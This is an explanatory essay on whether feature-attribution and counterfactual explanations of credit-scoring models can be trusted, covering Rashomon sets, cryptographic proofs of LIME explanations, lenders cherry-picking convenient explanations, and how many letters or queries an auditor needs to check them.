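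How much this helps Alice depends on what she wants to know. The easiest comparison in the list is between the most and least important features. Yet Spieker and colleagues found that 26% to 33% of the features rated as nearly irrelevant still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance. In 33% to 70% of cases, the relative size of the top two attributions did not match the relative size of their effects. Alice's question about a raise concerns direction, and one of their tests comes close to it. They took pairs of models that agreed on the most important feature for a given input and checked whether changing that feature moved both predictions the same way. It did not for only 1% or 2% of the pairs on houses, but for 14% on wines. Those pairs came from routine training and resemble models A and B, although their attributions did not need to be identical.

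The trial covered 50 test inputs per dataset and no neural network close to the size of modern ones, and its results changed with the size of the perturbation, so it would be unwise to infer an error rate for credit scoring from it. Together with the evidence from the eight datasets, it suggests that how reliable an attribution is varies a great deal with the data and the question. Alice cannot tell from her letter whether hers is reliable.

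The rarity of bad cases would also protect her only if nobody went looking for them. The bank picks both the model and the explanation method. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) repeat an earlier attack to show that a provider can build a model that discriminates in practice while SHAP or LIME points to a harmless feature.

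### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The models in these trials illustrate the Rashomon effect, in which many models can fit the same data about equally well but rely on different features. A lender that trains a credit model usually gets one of many that would have worked about as well. If these models' explanations differ, it may seem that none of the explanations deserves trust.

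The differences can be large. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained neural networks to read electrocardiograms, changing only the random seed between runs. The networks all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets, focusing on cases where both models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of these, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the model built from decision trees puts most weight on prior convictions, while the logistic regression puts most weight on age.

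Thackshanaramana found much closer agreement between models of the same type than between models of different types, and attributed the difference to what each type can represent. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, regardless of the other features' values. Decision trees can respond to combinations of features, and SHAP has to divide the joint effect among those features.

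If two models work differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. Rawal and colleagues make this a principle for judging explanations, and they object to scoring methods that reward an explainer for giving the same answer about every model. The worry is that explanations may differ when the models work the same way, or match when the models work differently.

Spieker and colleagues also tested for this. When two models had different top features, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. On the house data, this condition failed for 76% of such pairs under SHAP and 72% under LIME, and on the wine data for 66% under SHAP. They suspect that many of the differences came from the explanation method rather than the models. However, only about one pair in ten had different top features under SHAP, and far fewer did under LIME. On the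 wine data, LIME gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether that feature simply dominates or LIME hides real differences between the models. If LIME hides them, proving which of the 27 models is in use would add almost nothing to a LIME explanation, since the user would have received the same one anyway.

The gap between this low rate of disagreement and the 35.4% in Thackshanaramana's preprint may come from differences between the two trials. Spieker and colleagues compared only the top feature, and all the models that qualified for their trial were built from decision trees. Thackshanaramana compared whole rankings and found the sharpest disagreements between trees and other types of model.

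### What remains once the model is fixed

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) state the Rashomon effect as a theorem in their May preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*. They claim that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the ranking survives retraining, and "complete" means that it ranks every feature without ties, not that the attributions add up. Their example is a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Because the two overlap, one training run may rely more on income and the next on the ratio. Over 20 runs, they write, SHAP can rank income as the main factor about half the time. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change between runs, so a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about some of the models. Declaring the two features tied avoids this conflict,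 but the ranking is then no longer complete.

This central argument is only a few lines long and looks sound, but the rest needs more caution. The three researchers are independent, and they misdescribe the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties. They report that a proof-checking program has verified 305 of their theorems and lemmas. The program can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real credit models satisfy those assumptions.

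For Alice, the conflict mostly disappears. According to Caraker and colleagues, a ranking for a single model can be both faithful and complete, and lacks only stability under retraining. One model produced her refusal, and her proof ties the bank to that model, so she doesn't need a reason that would also hold for models the bank might have trained instead. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, but this would serve her badly because the average describes models that were not used to decide her application.

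*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. This seriously limits a researcher who wants to learn what causes people to default. It also matters to Alice if she wants to challenge the bank's choice of model, since an equally accurate one might have accepted her. If she only wants to know why this model turned her down, verifying its identity confirms that she is asking about the right model.

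Even when the model is fixed, different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Rawal and colleagues show how four common methods explain one neural network's classification of a patient as diabetic. A method based on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change to each input, ranked a family history score first. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients both counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes, but the main factor against it was insulin according to LIME and blood pressure according to Integrated Gradients.

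Models A and B show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. At Alice's income, the gradient of model B is −2 because the curve is falling there. Her SHAP value under the same model is +1 because she scores higher than the baseline, someone with no income. Both numbers are right despite their opposite signs, because the gradient measures the effect of a small raise and the SHAP value measures the difference from the baseline.

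*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and concludes that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, such as the choice of reference or the method of perturbing the input. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Unless those assumptions are stated, "income accounts for 18 points" is not a definite claim, and even an auditor who holds the registered weights could not tell whether it is true.

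## Is it enough to prove that the explanation was computed correctly?

Alice's bank could extend its proof from the score to the explanation by proving that it ran a stated explanation program on the registered model and that the reasons it sent her are the program's output. Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof, a system of this kind for LIME, and tested it on credit data. Such a proof prevents several kinds of deception by the bank. The letter could still mislead Alice, because LIME may describe the model badly and because the bank chooses the method, its settings, and which of several true results to report.

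### LIME step by step

Written out in full, LIME takes five steps:

1. It makes *n* artificial applications *z₁, …, zₙ* by randomly altering Alice's application *x*.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the outputs *f(zᵢ)*.
3. It gives each one a weight, *πᵢ* = exp(−*d(x, zᵢ)*²/*σ*²), where *d* is the distance from Alice's application. The bandwidth *σ* determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
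4. It fits a linear formula, choosing the coefficients *w* that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ *πᵢ*(*f(zᵢ)* − *w·zᵢ*)², plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this kind of fit a LASSO.
5. It reports the *K* features with the largest coefficients, ignoring their signs.

Whoever runs LIME has to choose *n*, *σ*, *K* and how widely to scatter the artificial applications.

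### What ExpProof proves

Before any customer applies, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number, *r_p*. It either publishes the LIME settings or commits to them as well. The model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers, is public.

When Alice applies, her phone sends a random number, *r_v*. The bank adds it to *r_p* and feeds the sum into a hash function, which generates the artificial applications. The bank fixed *r_p* before it saw *r_v*, so it cannot steer the sampling, and it can no longer run LIME twenty times and send Alice the list it likes best. This only works if the bank gets a single number from her. If it could blame a dropped connection and ask for another, it would regain some choice.

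The bank then proves the model's outputs for Alice's application and for every artificial one. All these proofs refer to the same committed weights, so the bank cannot score Alice with one model and explain another.

It must also show that it fitted the linear formula properly. Solving the LASSO inside the proof would be slow, so ExpProof checks the bank's solution instead. Every LASSO problem has a companion, called its dual, and any permitted solution *v* of the dual gives a lower bound *g(v)* on the error that any coefficients could achieve. If *l(w)* is the penalised error of the bank's coefficients and *w\** are the best possible ones, then

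*g(v)* ≤ *l(w\*)* ≤ *l(w)*

The difference between the two ends, *l(w)* − *g(v)*, is the duality gap. Suppose the bank's coefficients have an error of 0.301 and the dual gives a lower bound of 0.300. Then no other coefficients can reduce the error by more than 0.001, and the proof can establish this without finding the best coefficients. The check also allows for the rounding that such proofs require.

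This compares the bank's formula only with other linear formulas, so an error of 0.301 may be close to the lowest possible with a linear formula and still be a poor fit.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard datasets: Adult (14 features), Credit (23) and German Credit (20). For each, they trained a neural network with two layers of 16 hidden units and ran LIME with 300 artificial applications and up to five reported features. Rounding the weights to four decimal places lowered the networks' accuracy by about 1%. On a server with 64 processors, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was at most 13 kilobytes. That is practical for a loan decision. But each explanation needs 300 runs of the model inside the proof, so proving time would rise steeply with larger models. At the 21.8 seconds that Xia and colleagues list for one GPT-2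 inference, 300 separate proofs would take nearly two hours.

### A correct computation with the wrong neighbourhood

The registered model in Alice's case requires an income above $90,000 on her side of the river and $38,000 on the other. Suppose the bank runs LIME on the model's decisions (approve or refuse), and consider three ways of scattering the artificial applications around hers:

| Incomes sampled | Addresses sampled | Model's decisions | Features LIME reports |
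|---|---|---|---|
| $39,000 to $41,000 | Alice's side only | All refused | None |
| $20,000 to $120,000 | Alice's side only | Approved above $90,000 | Income |
| $39,000 to $41,000 | Both sides | Approved across the river | Address |

ExpProof would certify any of these explanations because they all come from the right model and a correct run of LIME, but only one of them shows Alice that her address mattered.

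Yadav and colleagues address the empty explanation in the top row with a variant called BorderLIME. It moves away from the application in several random directions until the decision flips, then runs LIME at the nearest point where that happened. For the neural networks, this raised the averages to 4.85 minutes for proving, 0.30 seconds for verification and 18.3 kilobytes for proof size. Alice would then get a reason, but which one would depend on whether BorderLIME reached a higher income or the other side of the river first. That would depend in turn on how the bank scaled the two features.

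Yadav and colleagues tested the explanations' faithfulness separately, outside the proof. They sampled 1,000 new points around each application and counted how often LIME's formula and the model gave the same decision. Agreement improved when they raised the number of artificial applications from 300 to 5,000. A bank can generate a valid proof with either setting, and the file sent to Alice's phone does not include a score for how well the formula matches the model near her application.

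Even a good score would not show which explanation to believe. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on how LIME and SHAP are affected by the way a numerical feature is represented, for example as an exact number or as a range. LIME's local fit stayed almost constant even when its attributions changed.

In their paper, Yadav and colleagues list three conditions for a trustworthy explanation. It must be faithful and stable, it must withstand realistic attacks, and the customer must be able to verify it while the model stays confidential. ExpProof addresses only verification, and they call it complementary to work on the other conditions. In their lay summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they make the stronger claims that organisations can prove their explanations "accurate" and that the system ensures explanations are "truthful".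 The theorem in the paper supports the narrower claim that the explanation is what LIME produces for the committed model and settings.

### How much the choice of method matters

A bank can get a convenient explanation without tampering with the computation. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) explain that it can leave the model and the data alone and instead switch to another explanation method, change the settings or the implementation, or rerun a method that has a random component until it likes the result. They note that the explanation it sends will still be "technically correct".

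They illustrate this with an applicant from the Australian Credit dataset whom a model had refused. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms, and nine found a change that would have reversed the decision. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account status, another only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching between algorithms, a provider could get any feature it wanted into the explanation. According to Goethals and colleagues, *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) confirmed on several datasets and classifiers that a provider can often include or leave out a particular feature in this way.

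Feature attribution methods offer a similar choice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, which has more features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put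 the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time in their lists of the 11 most important words. But when ranking patches of an image by importance, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches.

The choice of explanation method can matter even between SHAP and LIME, the two best-known. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP found the same ten most important features on the German Credit dataset, but LIME's top ten included only six of them. A lender could replace the other four by switching from SHAP to LIME.

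Sarpong and Commey object to reading such figures as error rates. Methods with different assumptions calculate different quantities, so a disagreement points to an unstable method only if everything else is the same, for instance when one method with fixed settings gives different rankings on different runs. This makes Alice's problem harder, because she cannot accuse the bank of a mistake if it chooses, from several correct attributions, the one that suits it.

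Reruns of a single method can also disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and application. SHAP fills in missing features with values from a sample of other people's records, called the background, and the researchers drew a new background of 100 records for each run. In their opening example, a neural network refuses a loan with high confidence. One run lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the main reasons, while another lists savings, checking account and credit history.

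That example is extreme. On German Credit and on a diabetes dataset, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs with this type of network. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset, two runs had different leading features 42.9% of the time. The numbers had barely changed, but several were so close that a small shift could reorder them. If a lender reports only the top few reasons, these small shifts change what its letters say.

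A bank could reduce this variation by replacing the random background with a fixed summary of its data. Hwang and colleagues tested one such summary, which groups similar records into clusters. The results became much more repeatable, but they often differed from the results with the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. They point out that the summary defines a different target, so the difference isn't simply an error. Still, Alice shouldn't assume that a repeatable explanation is accurate.

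### Five true answers to one question

Counterfactuals may look safer, because a statement such as "you would have been accepted with €3,000 more" is either true of the model or not. But many of them can be true at once. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, consider a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. A model refuses her a loan, and the bank's software finds five altered applications that the model would have accepted:

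| Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features (a rule called sparsity), it has to tell her that she would have been accepted had she earned €3,000 more and been a man. That explanation would be strong evidence of discrimination.

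The bank could instead choose the altered application closest to hers, a rule known as proximity. To calculate distance, Hinns and colleagues divide the change in income by €10,000 and the change in age by five years, which are the ranges in this set, and count a change of gender or contract as 1. They square these numbers, add them up and take the square root. The application in the top row is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 away from hers, and the one with an income of €26,000 is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 away, so the bank would choose the second. It can then tell the applicant that she would have been accepted if she had earned €1,000 more, held a permanent contract and been a year older.

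Both letters are true, and both rules are defensible. Even within the proximity rule, the result depends on how the bank scales income. If the bank divided income by a range of €20,000, the two distances would be 1.011 and 1.021, and the answer that mentions gender would come first again.

Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the rule the provider was supposed to follow. A provider can hide this by looking at the candidates first and then announcing a rule that ranks its favourite first. The researchers call this omittance. If a provider tried ranking by sparsity before settling on proximity, a proof that the software correctly ranked the candidates by proximity would be valid, but it would not reveal the earlier attempt.

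Having several answers isn't necessarily a defect. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that a provider can single out one counterfactual by defining an order of preference over sets of features. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often inform people better than one, and the woman in the example would benefit from seeing all five. But somebody has to choose the order or the set, and a bank could defend a choice that leaves out gender. It is sensible to exclude gender from advice about reapplying, because applicants can't act on it, but the exclusion also hides the best ground for contesting the decision.

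### Can an auditor detect cherry-picking?

Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoids mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. They used the Adult dataset and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals partly at random.

With full access, the auditor has the code, the model, the random seeds (the numbers that determine each random run) and the ranking rule that the provider claims to use. The provider generated ten candidate explanations per person. When it claimed to rank them by proximity, the auditor could rerun the procedure and see that the provider had not always reported the closest one. When it claimed to rank them by sparsity, many candidates tied, and the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In eight of the first 100, the reported explanation was worse than the best one available.

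If 8% is typical, an auditor who checks ten random cases will miss the manipulation about 43% of the time, but one who checks 50 will miss it less than 2% of the time. An auditor with full access and a decent sample therefore has a good chance of catching a provider that breaks its stated rule, but not one that chose its rule after looking at the results and then followed it.

With partial access, the auditor may know the method but not the seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. In one run of each pair, DiCE could change any feature, and in the other it could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average to reverse a decision, even though it had fewer features to change. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so chance affects the result as much as the restriction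 does. An auditor who relies on quality scores therefore often can't tell manipulation from chance. These tests didn't cover the simpler check of counting how often the explanations mention sex. If honest runs mention it regularly and the provider's never do, the auditor has grounds to ask why, though the provider may answer that it only lists things people can change.

Sometimes people have only the explanations, such as when refused applicants pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable in this setting if the provider could have used any model, method and rule. The applicants can do better if they know something about the model. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, but its letters imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. No linear model of income and gender behaves that way, so something in the bank's account must be false.

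### What a prior commitment takes away

Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules set in advance will work better than detection afterwards. A commitment is one way to set them, because it prevents the bank from choosing a rule once it has seen the candidates. How much this helps depends on what the bank commits to:

| What the bank could vary | What removes the choice for an individual customer | What the bank can still do beforehand |
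|---|---|---|
| The model it explains | A commitment to the weights and a proof that covers the explanation | Choose among equally accurate models |
| The random samples | A random number from the customer, used once | Nothing |
| The method and its settings | A commitment to one method and one set of settings for everybody | Try several on past applicants and register the most convenient |
| Which result it reports | A proof that covers the ranking rule and the way it breaks ties | Choose a rule that tends to favour harmless features |

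ExpProof covers much of this for LIME. Its proof includes the ranking step, so the bank must report the features with the largest coefficients. It does not cover turning those features into a phrase such as "income insufficient". If the bank commits to its settings without publishing them, Alice learns only that they haven't changed. She can't tell whether LIME ever sampled an address across the river.

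A commitment made in advance prevents the bank from tailoring an explanation to Alice, but the bank can still tailor its explanations to its customers in general. It could test fifty configurations on last year's applicants, register the one whose explanations mention ZIP codes least often, and use it from then on, and every proof would be valid. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to agree on standards for methods, ranking rules and permitted changes, with random seeds that the provider doesn't choose. If a regulator prescribed all of these, the bank would have no discretion in explaining a decision, though the prescribed method might suit its model badly.

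The bank would also still choose the model, and that choice can affect the explanations more than rerunning the explanation method. Thackshanaramana ran TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, ten times on the same input and got identical results. KernelSHAP varied slightly, with a variance of 0.007, while the variance between models was about 20 times larger. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite on their larger datasets, where rerunning SHAP caused more disagreement than retraining the model. This may be because they retrained models of the same type, whereas Thackshanaramana also compared different types. In either case, a bank that trains several equally accurate models can compare their explanations before deciding which one to register. Yadav and colleagues add that a provider can train a model to produce innocuous explanations for biased decisions, which ExpProof cannot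 prevent.

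## Can users test explanations by comparing them with the model's answers?

Alice cannot judge her letter by reading it, but if the bank's applicants share their applications, decisions and letters, somebody can check whether the reasons fit the decisions. Anyone who can query the model can also see its decision for a person who earns $45,000 and otherwise matches Alice.

A user cannot detect a dishonest provider from a single letter. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives them a different reason. The bank can do the same through model swapping, by explaining a substitute model that ignores ZIP codes but also refuses Alice. When Alice checks the explanation against her application and the refusal, it matches both. A suitable substitute always exists, because the bank could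 use a model that refuses only applicants whose details, apart from ZIP code, exactly match Alice's.

A model that ignores ZIP codes must make the same decision for two applicants who differ only in ZIP code. If such a pair received different decisions, it would show that the bank's model does use ZIP codes. Associations test nightclubs for discrimination on the same principle. Such pairs are rare among ordinary applicants, however. When Le Merrer and Trédan tried the attack with a neural network on the German Credit data, an observer who compared several explanations was still unlikely to find a contradiction.

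### How many letters would an auditor need?

Suppose applicants give an auditor all their applications, decisions and explanations. The auditor cannot choose the applications or query the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many of these cases the auditor needs to find out whether the explanations match the model.

A local explanation of application *x* can be treated as a pair (*R_x*, *g_x*), where *R_x* is a region around *x* and *g_x* is a simple rule that should agree with the model *f* inside that region. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, produces a box-shaped region and a constant rule. LIME and gradient methods imply a roughly ball-shaped region and a linear rule.

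The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

*L(x)* = Pr[*g_x(x′)* ≠ *f(x′)* | *x′* ∈ *R_x*]

The auditor chooses a tolerance *γ*, such as 10%. The explainability loss is the share of customers whose explanations have a local loss of at least *γ*. The locality *λ* is the share of the population in the smallest region the provider uses.

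The claim that Alice would have got the loan if she earned $5,000 more might, as a local explanation, cover everyone who earns between $40,000 and $50,000, with the rule "approve anyone who earns at least $45,000". Suppose 60 of every 100 such applicants live on Alice's side of the river and 40 on the other, and half of each group earns less than $45,000. The model refuses everyone on her side and accepts everyone on the other. The rule is therefore wrong about the 30 people on her side who earn $45,000 or more and the 20 people across the river who earn less, so the local loss is 50%.

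An auditor could estimate such losses by splitting the letters in half and testing each explanation from one half on the people in the other half who fall in its region. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that the following number of letters is enough:

*n* ≈ 1/*ε₂*² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε₁*²)

Here *ε₂* is the permitted error in the final percentage, and *ε₁* sets how far a loss can be from the tolerance *γ* and still count either way. With *γ* at 10%, *ε₁* at 0.5 (so losses between 5% and 15% can count either way) and *ε₂* at 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 40,000 letters if every region covers at least 1% of applicants. A large lender's customers could supply that many.

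They also prove that no other procedure can do much better in the worst case. For any auditor and almost any population, there is a model and a set of box-shaped explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the auditor has too few letters. The number of letters needed grows almost as fast as 1/*λ*. Combining a little evidence from each of many regions doesn't help in their construction, because seeing only a few people from a region reveals nothing about which model the bank is using.

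The regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a population spread evenly over three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. An explainer must describe the model near a person on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for any flat boundary to separate them, and the rule is wrong for at least one sixth of the people inside. To do better, the explainer must choose a ball that covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that is 3⁻¹⁹, or about one person in 1.16 billion. For regions of that size, the earlier calculation gives about 465 billion letters instead of 40,000.

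The spheres are an artificial case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that auditors can check Anchors on tables with few features, and they expect the most trouble with images. Credit data probably falls in between. An application may have 20 entries, but many rise and fall together, so applicants may be much less thinly spread than they would be if the 20 features were independent.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by another route in *Learning Conditional Averages*. They study how to predict the average decision in the region around each person, which is what an auditor needs for explanations with a constant rule, such as Anchors. The amount of data needed depends partly on how many people can be found who lie outside each other's regions and whose own regions each contain someone with the opposite decision. That number is large when there are many small,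 separate regions. Even an auditor who knows the model perfectly can lack enough data, because the averages also depend on how many people of each kind apply. An auditor with full access to the model weights at Alice's bank could not tell from them alone how many real applicants an explanation gets wrong.

The bounds do not cover SHAP, since a list of Shapley values does not include a region or a rule to test. They also concern estimating accurately how often explanations fail, whereas one contradiction can refute a single letter. If Alice's letter claimed that the bank refuses everyone like her who earns less than $45,000, one approved applicant who fitted that description would disprove it.

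Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing the audit necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be trustworthy. For example, an explanation whose region covers only Alice's side of the river, with the rule "approve above $90,000", has a local loss of zero but conceals the lower requirement on the other side.

### Do people with the same reason get the same decision?

An auditor who has no regions to check can look for explanations that recur. Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures for this. Consistency is the probability that two people with the same explanation also get the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that a person gets the same decision as someone whose explanation is also true of them, even if they received a different explanation. For example, if a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give every photograph with a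 zebra that label.

Refusal letters would pass the consistency test automatically, because a lender sends them only to people it has refused. The sufficiency test is more demanding. If Alice's letter gave "income below $45,000" as the reason, the auditor would look for people who earn less than that and got the loan, and would find them across the river. The pool would therefore have to include approved applicants, who have little reason to join. The bank can also avoid the test by giving a vague reason such as "income insufficient", because without a threshold nobody can tell who else the reason applies to.

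To estimate either measure, the auditor takes each person in turn, finds the others who share the explanation (or whom it fits) and records what fraction of them got the same decision. If there is nobody else, the person counts as zero. The average over everyone is the estimate. With *k* possible explanations, Dasgupta and colleagues guarantee a mean squared error of at most *ε* from this many records:

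*n* ≥ *k* × (12/*ε*) × log(3/*ε*)

For 20 stock phrases and an *ε* of 0.01, which means a typical error of about 0.1, that comes to roughly 137,000 records. Fewer are often enough in practice, but the number still rises with the variety of explanations. In one experiment, the explanations came from the same decision tree that made the predictions, so the true scores were 1. When the tree had 2,048 leaves, each with its own explanation, the estimate needed 4,300 records to reach even 0.9.

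More specific explanations are harder to check this way. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on one person's record from the Adult dataset with a loose setting and a strict one. The strict setting raised the estimated sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.98 but reduced the number of people who received the same explanation from 2,364 to 53. If every explanation is unique, a user cannot distinguish an explainer with perfect consistency from one that scores 0.5 with any finite sample.

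SHAP is perfectly consistent for any model, even where its attributions don't help predict the effect of a raise. The attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and a fixed baseline, so two people with identical lists of attributions must have identical scores. But an auditor with a pool of letters would hardly ever see the same list twice. On the Adult data, estimated consistency was only 0.02, and it rose to 0.95 once Dasgupta and colleagues rounded the values coarsely enough for lists to match.

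### Changing one entry and asking again

This is easier if Alice or an auditor can choose the applications. To test the letter's claim that she would have been accepted with $5,000 more income, Alice submits her own details with an income of $45,000. The model rejects the application, so the claim is false. She then puts her income back to $40,000 and changes her address to one across the river. The model accepts this application, so her address mattered.

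Having shown that SHAP can do no better than guessing at such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They work out how reliable it is for finding out whether a model responds to a feature. Suppose the score cannot change by more than *L* per unit of the feature. The user tries *n* random values within a range *δ* and looks for a change in the score. This never raises a false alarm, and if the score does change by *ε* somewhere in the range, the user will notice with a probability of at least

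1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))*ⁿ*

The formula works because a score that cannot jump must rise to its peak and fall again gradually, which gives random queries a range of values to hit. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries find the change 92% of the time.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, each query's chance of success drops to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000. Although a computer can quickly run that many queries on a credit model, a customer cannot file that many loan applications.

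The guarantee also depends on the user seeing the score. If the bank returns only "approved" or "refused", the user can't see a change in the score unless it crosses the cut-off. The bank must also agree to answer hypothetical questions, which it may refuse to do because enough answers would let a competitor reconstruct its model.

### Can explanations make an audit shorter?

An explanation can suggest what to ask a model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies whether it can also reduce the number of questions needed. In the paper, an auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as sex or ZIP code. The auditor chooses which applications to send and receives a decision and an explanation for each.

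Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature until a pair gets different decisions. If 1% of all possible pairs would get different decisions, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding one within about 300 pairs.

For a linear model, a single counterfactual can show an auditor whether the model uses an applicant's address. Suppose the model's weights are 3 for income and 4 for address (both on suitable scales). The smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it changes income and address in the ratio 3 to 4. If the address had a weight of zero, the closest counterfactual would leave it unchanged. This test works only if the bank reports the closest counterfactual by ordinary straight-line distance. If the bank instead chose to change as few features as possible, it could report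 a change in income alone, and the auditor would learn nothing about the address.

For decision trees, the explanation lists the conditions that the application met. If the feature being audited is on the list, the auditor stops. Otherwise, the auditor changes an entry so that the next application takes a different branch. Across 1,000 runs per tree, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri found that using explanations this way took far fewer queries. The audited feature was sex in the Adult and Credit datasets and type of wilderness area in Covertype, a forest dataset.

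| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Anchors helped less reliably. In the worst case they give no information beyond the model's decisions, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model of the Adult data.

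These savings depend on the provider giving truthful explanations. If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to use queries to check them. One query shows whether the changed application in a counterfactual really gets a different decision. It is harder to confirm that this is the closest such application, because the auditor has to search everything nearer to the original for another that gets a different decision. To check an anchor, the auditor can sample people from the box and count how many get the same decision. Estimating that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 queries. The random pairs needed only about 300 comparisons to detect a sensitivity that affects 1% of pairs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri therefore advise auditors who expect false explanations to do without explanations.

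### Why the answers must come from one model

Every test so far has combined several answers as evidence about one function *f*. A dishonest bank could undermine these tests by giving the auditor decisions and explanations from a harmless model while scoring customers with another. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri concede that their auditor could not detect this, and suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the queries instead.

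Alice's proof of identity can replace much of that third party's work. Suppose a man across the river who also earns $40,000 shows her his approval. If neither has a proof, the bank can say that it updated its model between the two applications. But if both have proofs that refer to the same commitment *c*, the same model produced both answers, so the difference must come from the applications. If the applications differ only in address, the address caused the different outcomes. Alice can therefore use other people's decisions to test her letter, although she could learn almost nothing about it from the proof alone.

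The proofs also make the pool harder to corrupt. A stranger who sends in an invented refusal cannot produce a valid proof for it, which protects both the bank and the other members. The bank also cannot switch to a more presentable model when it recognises an auditor's queries without changing the commitment.

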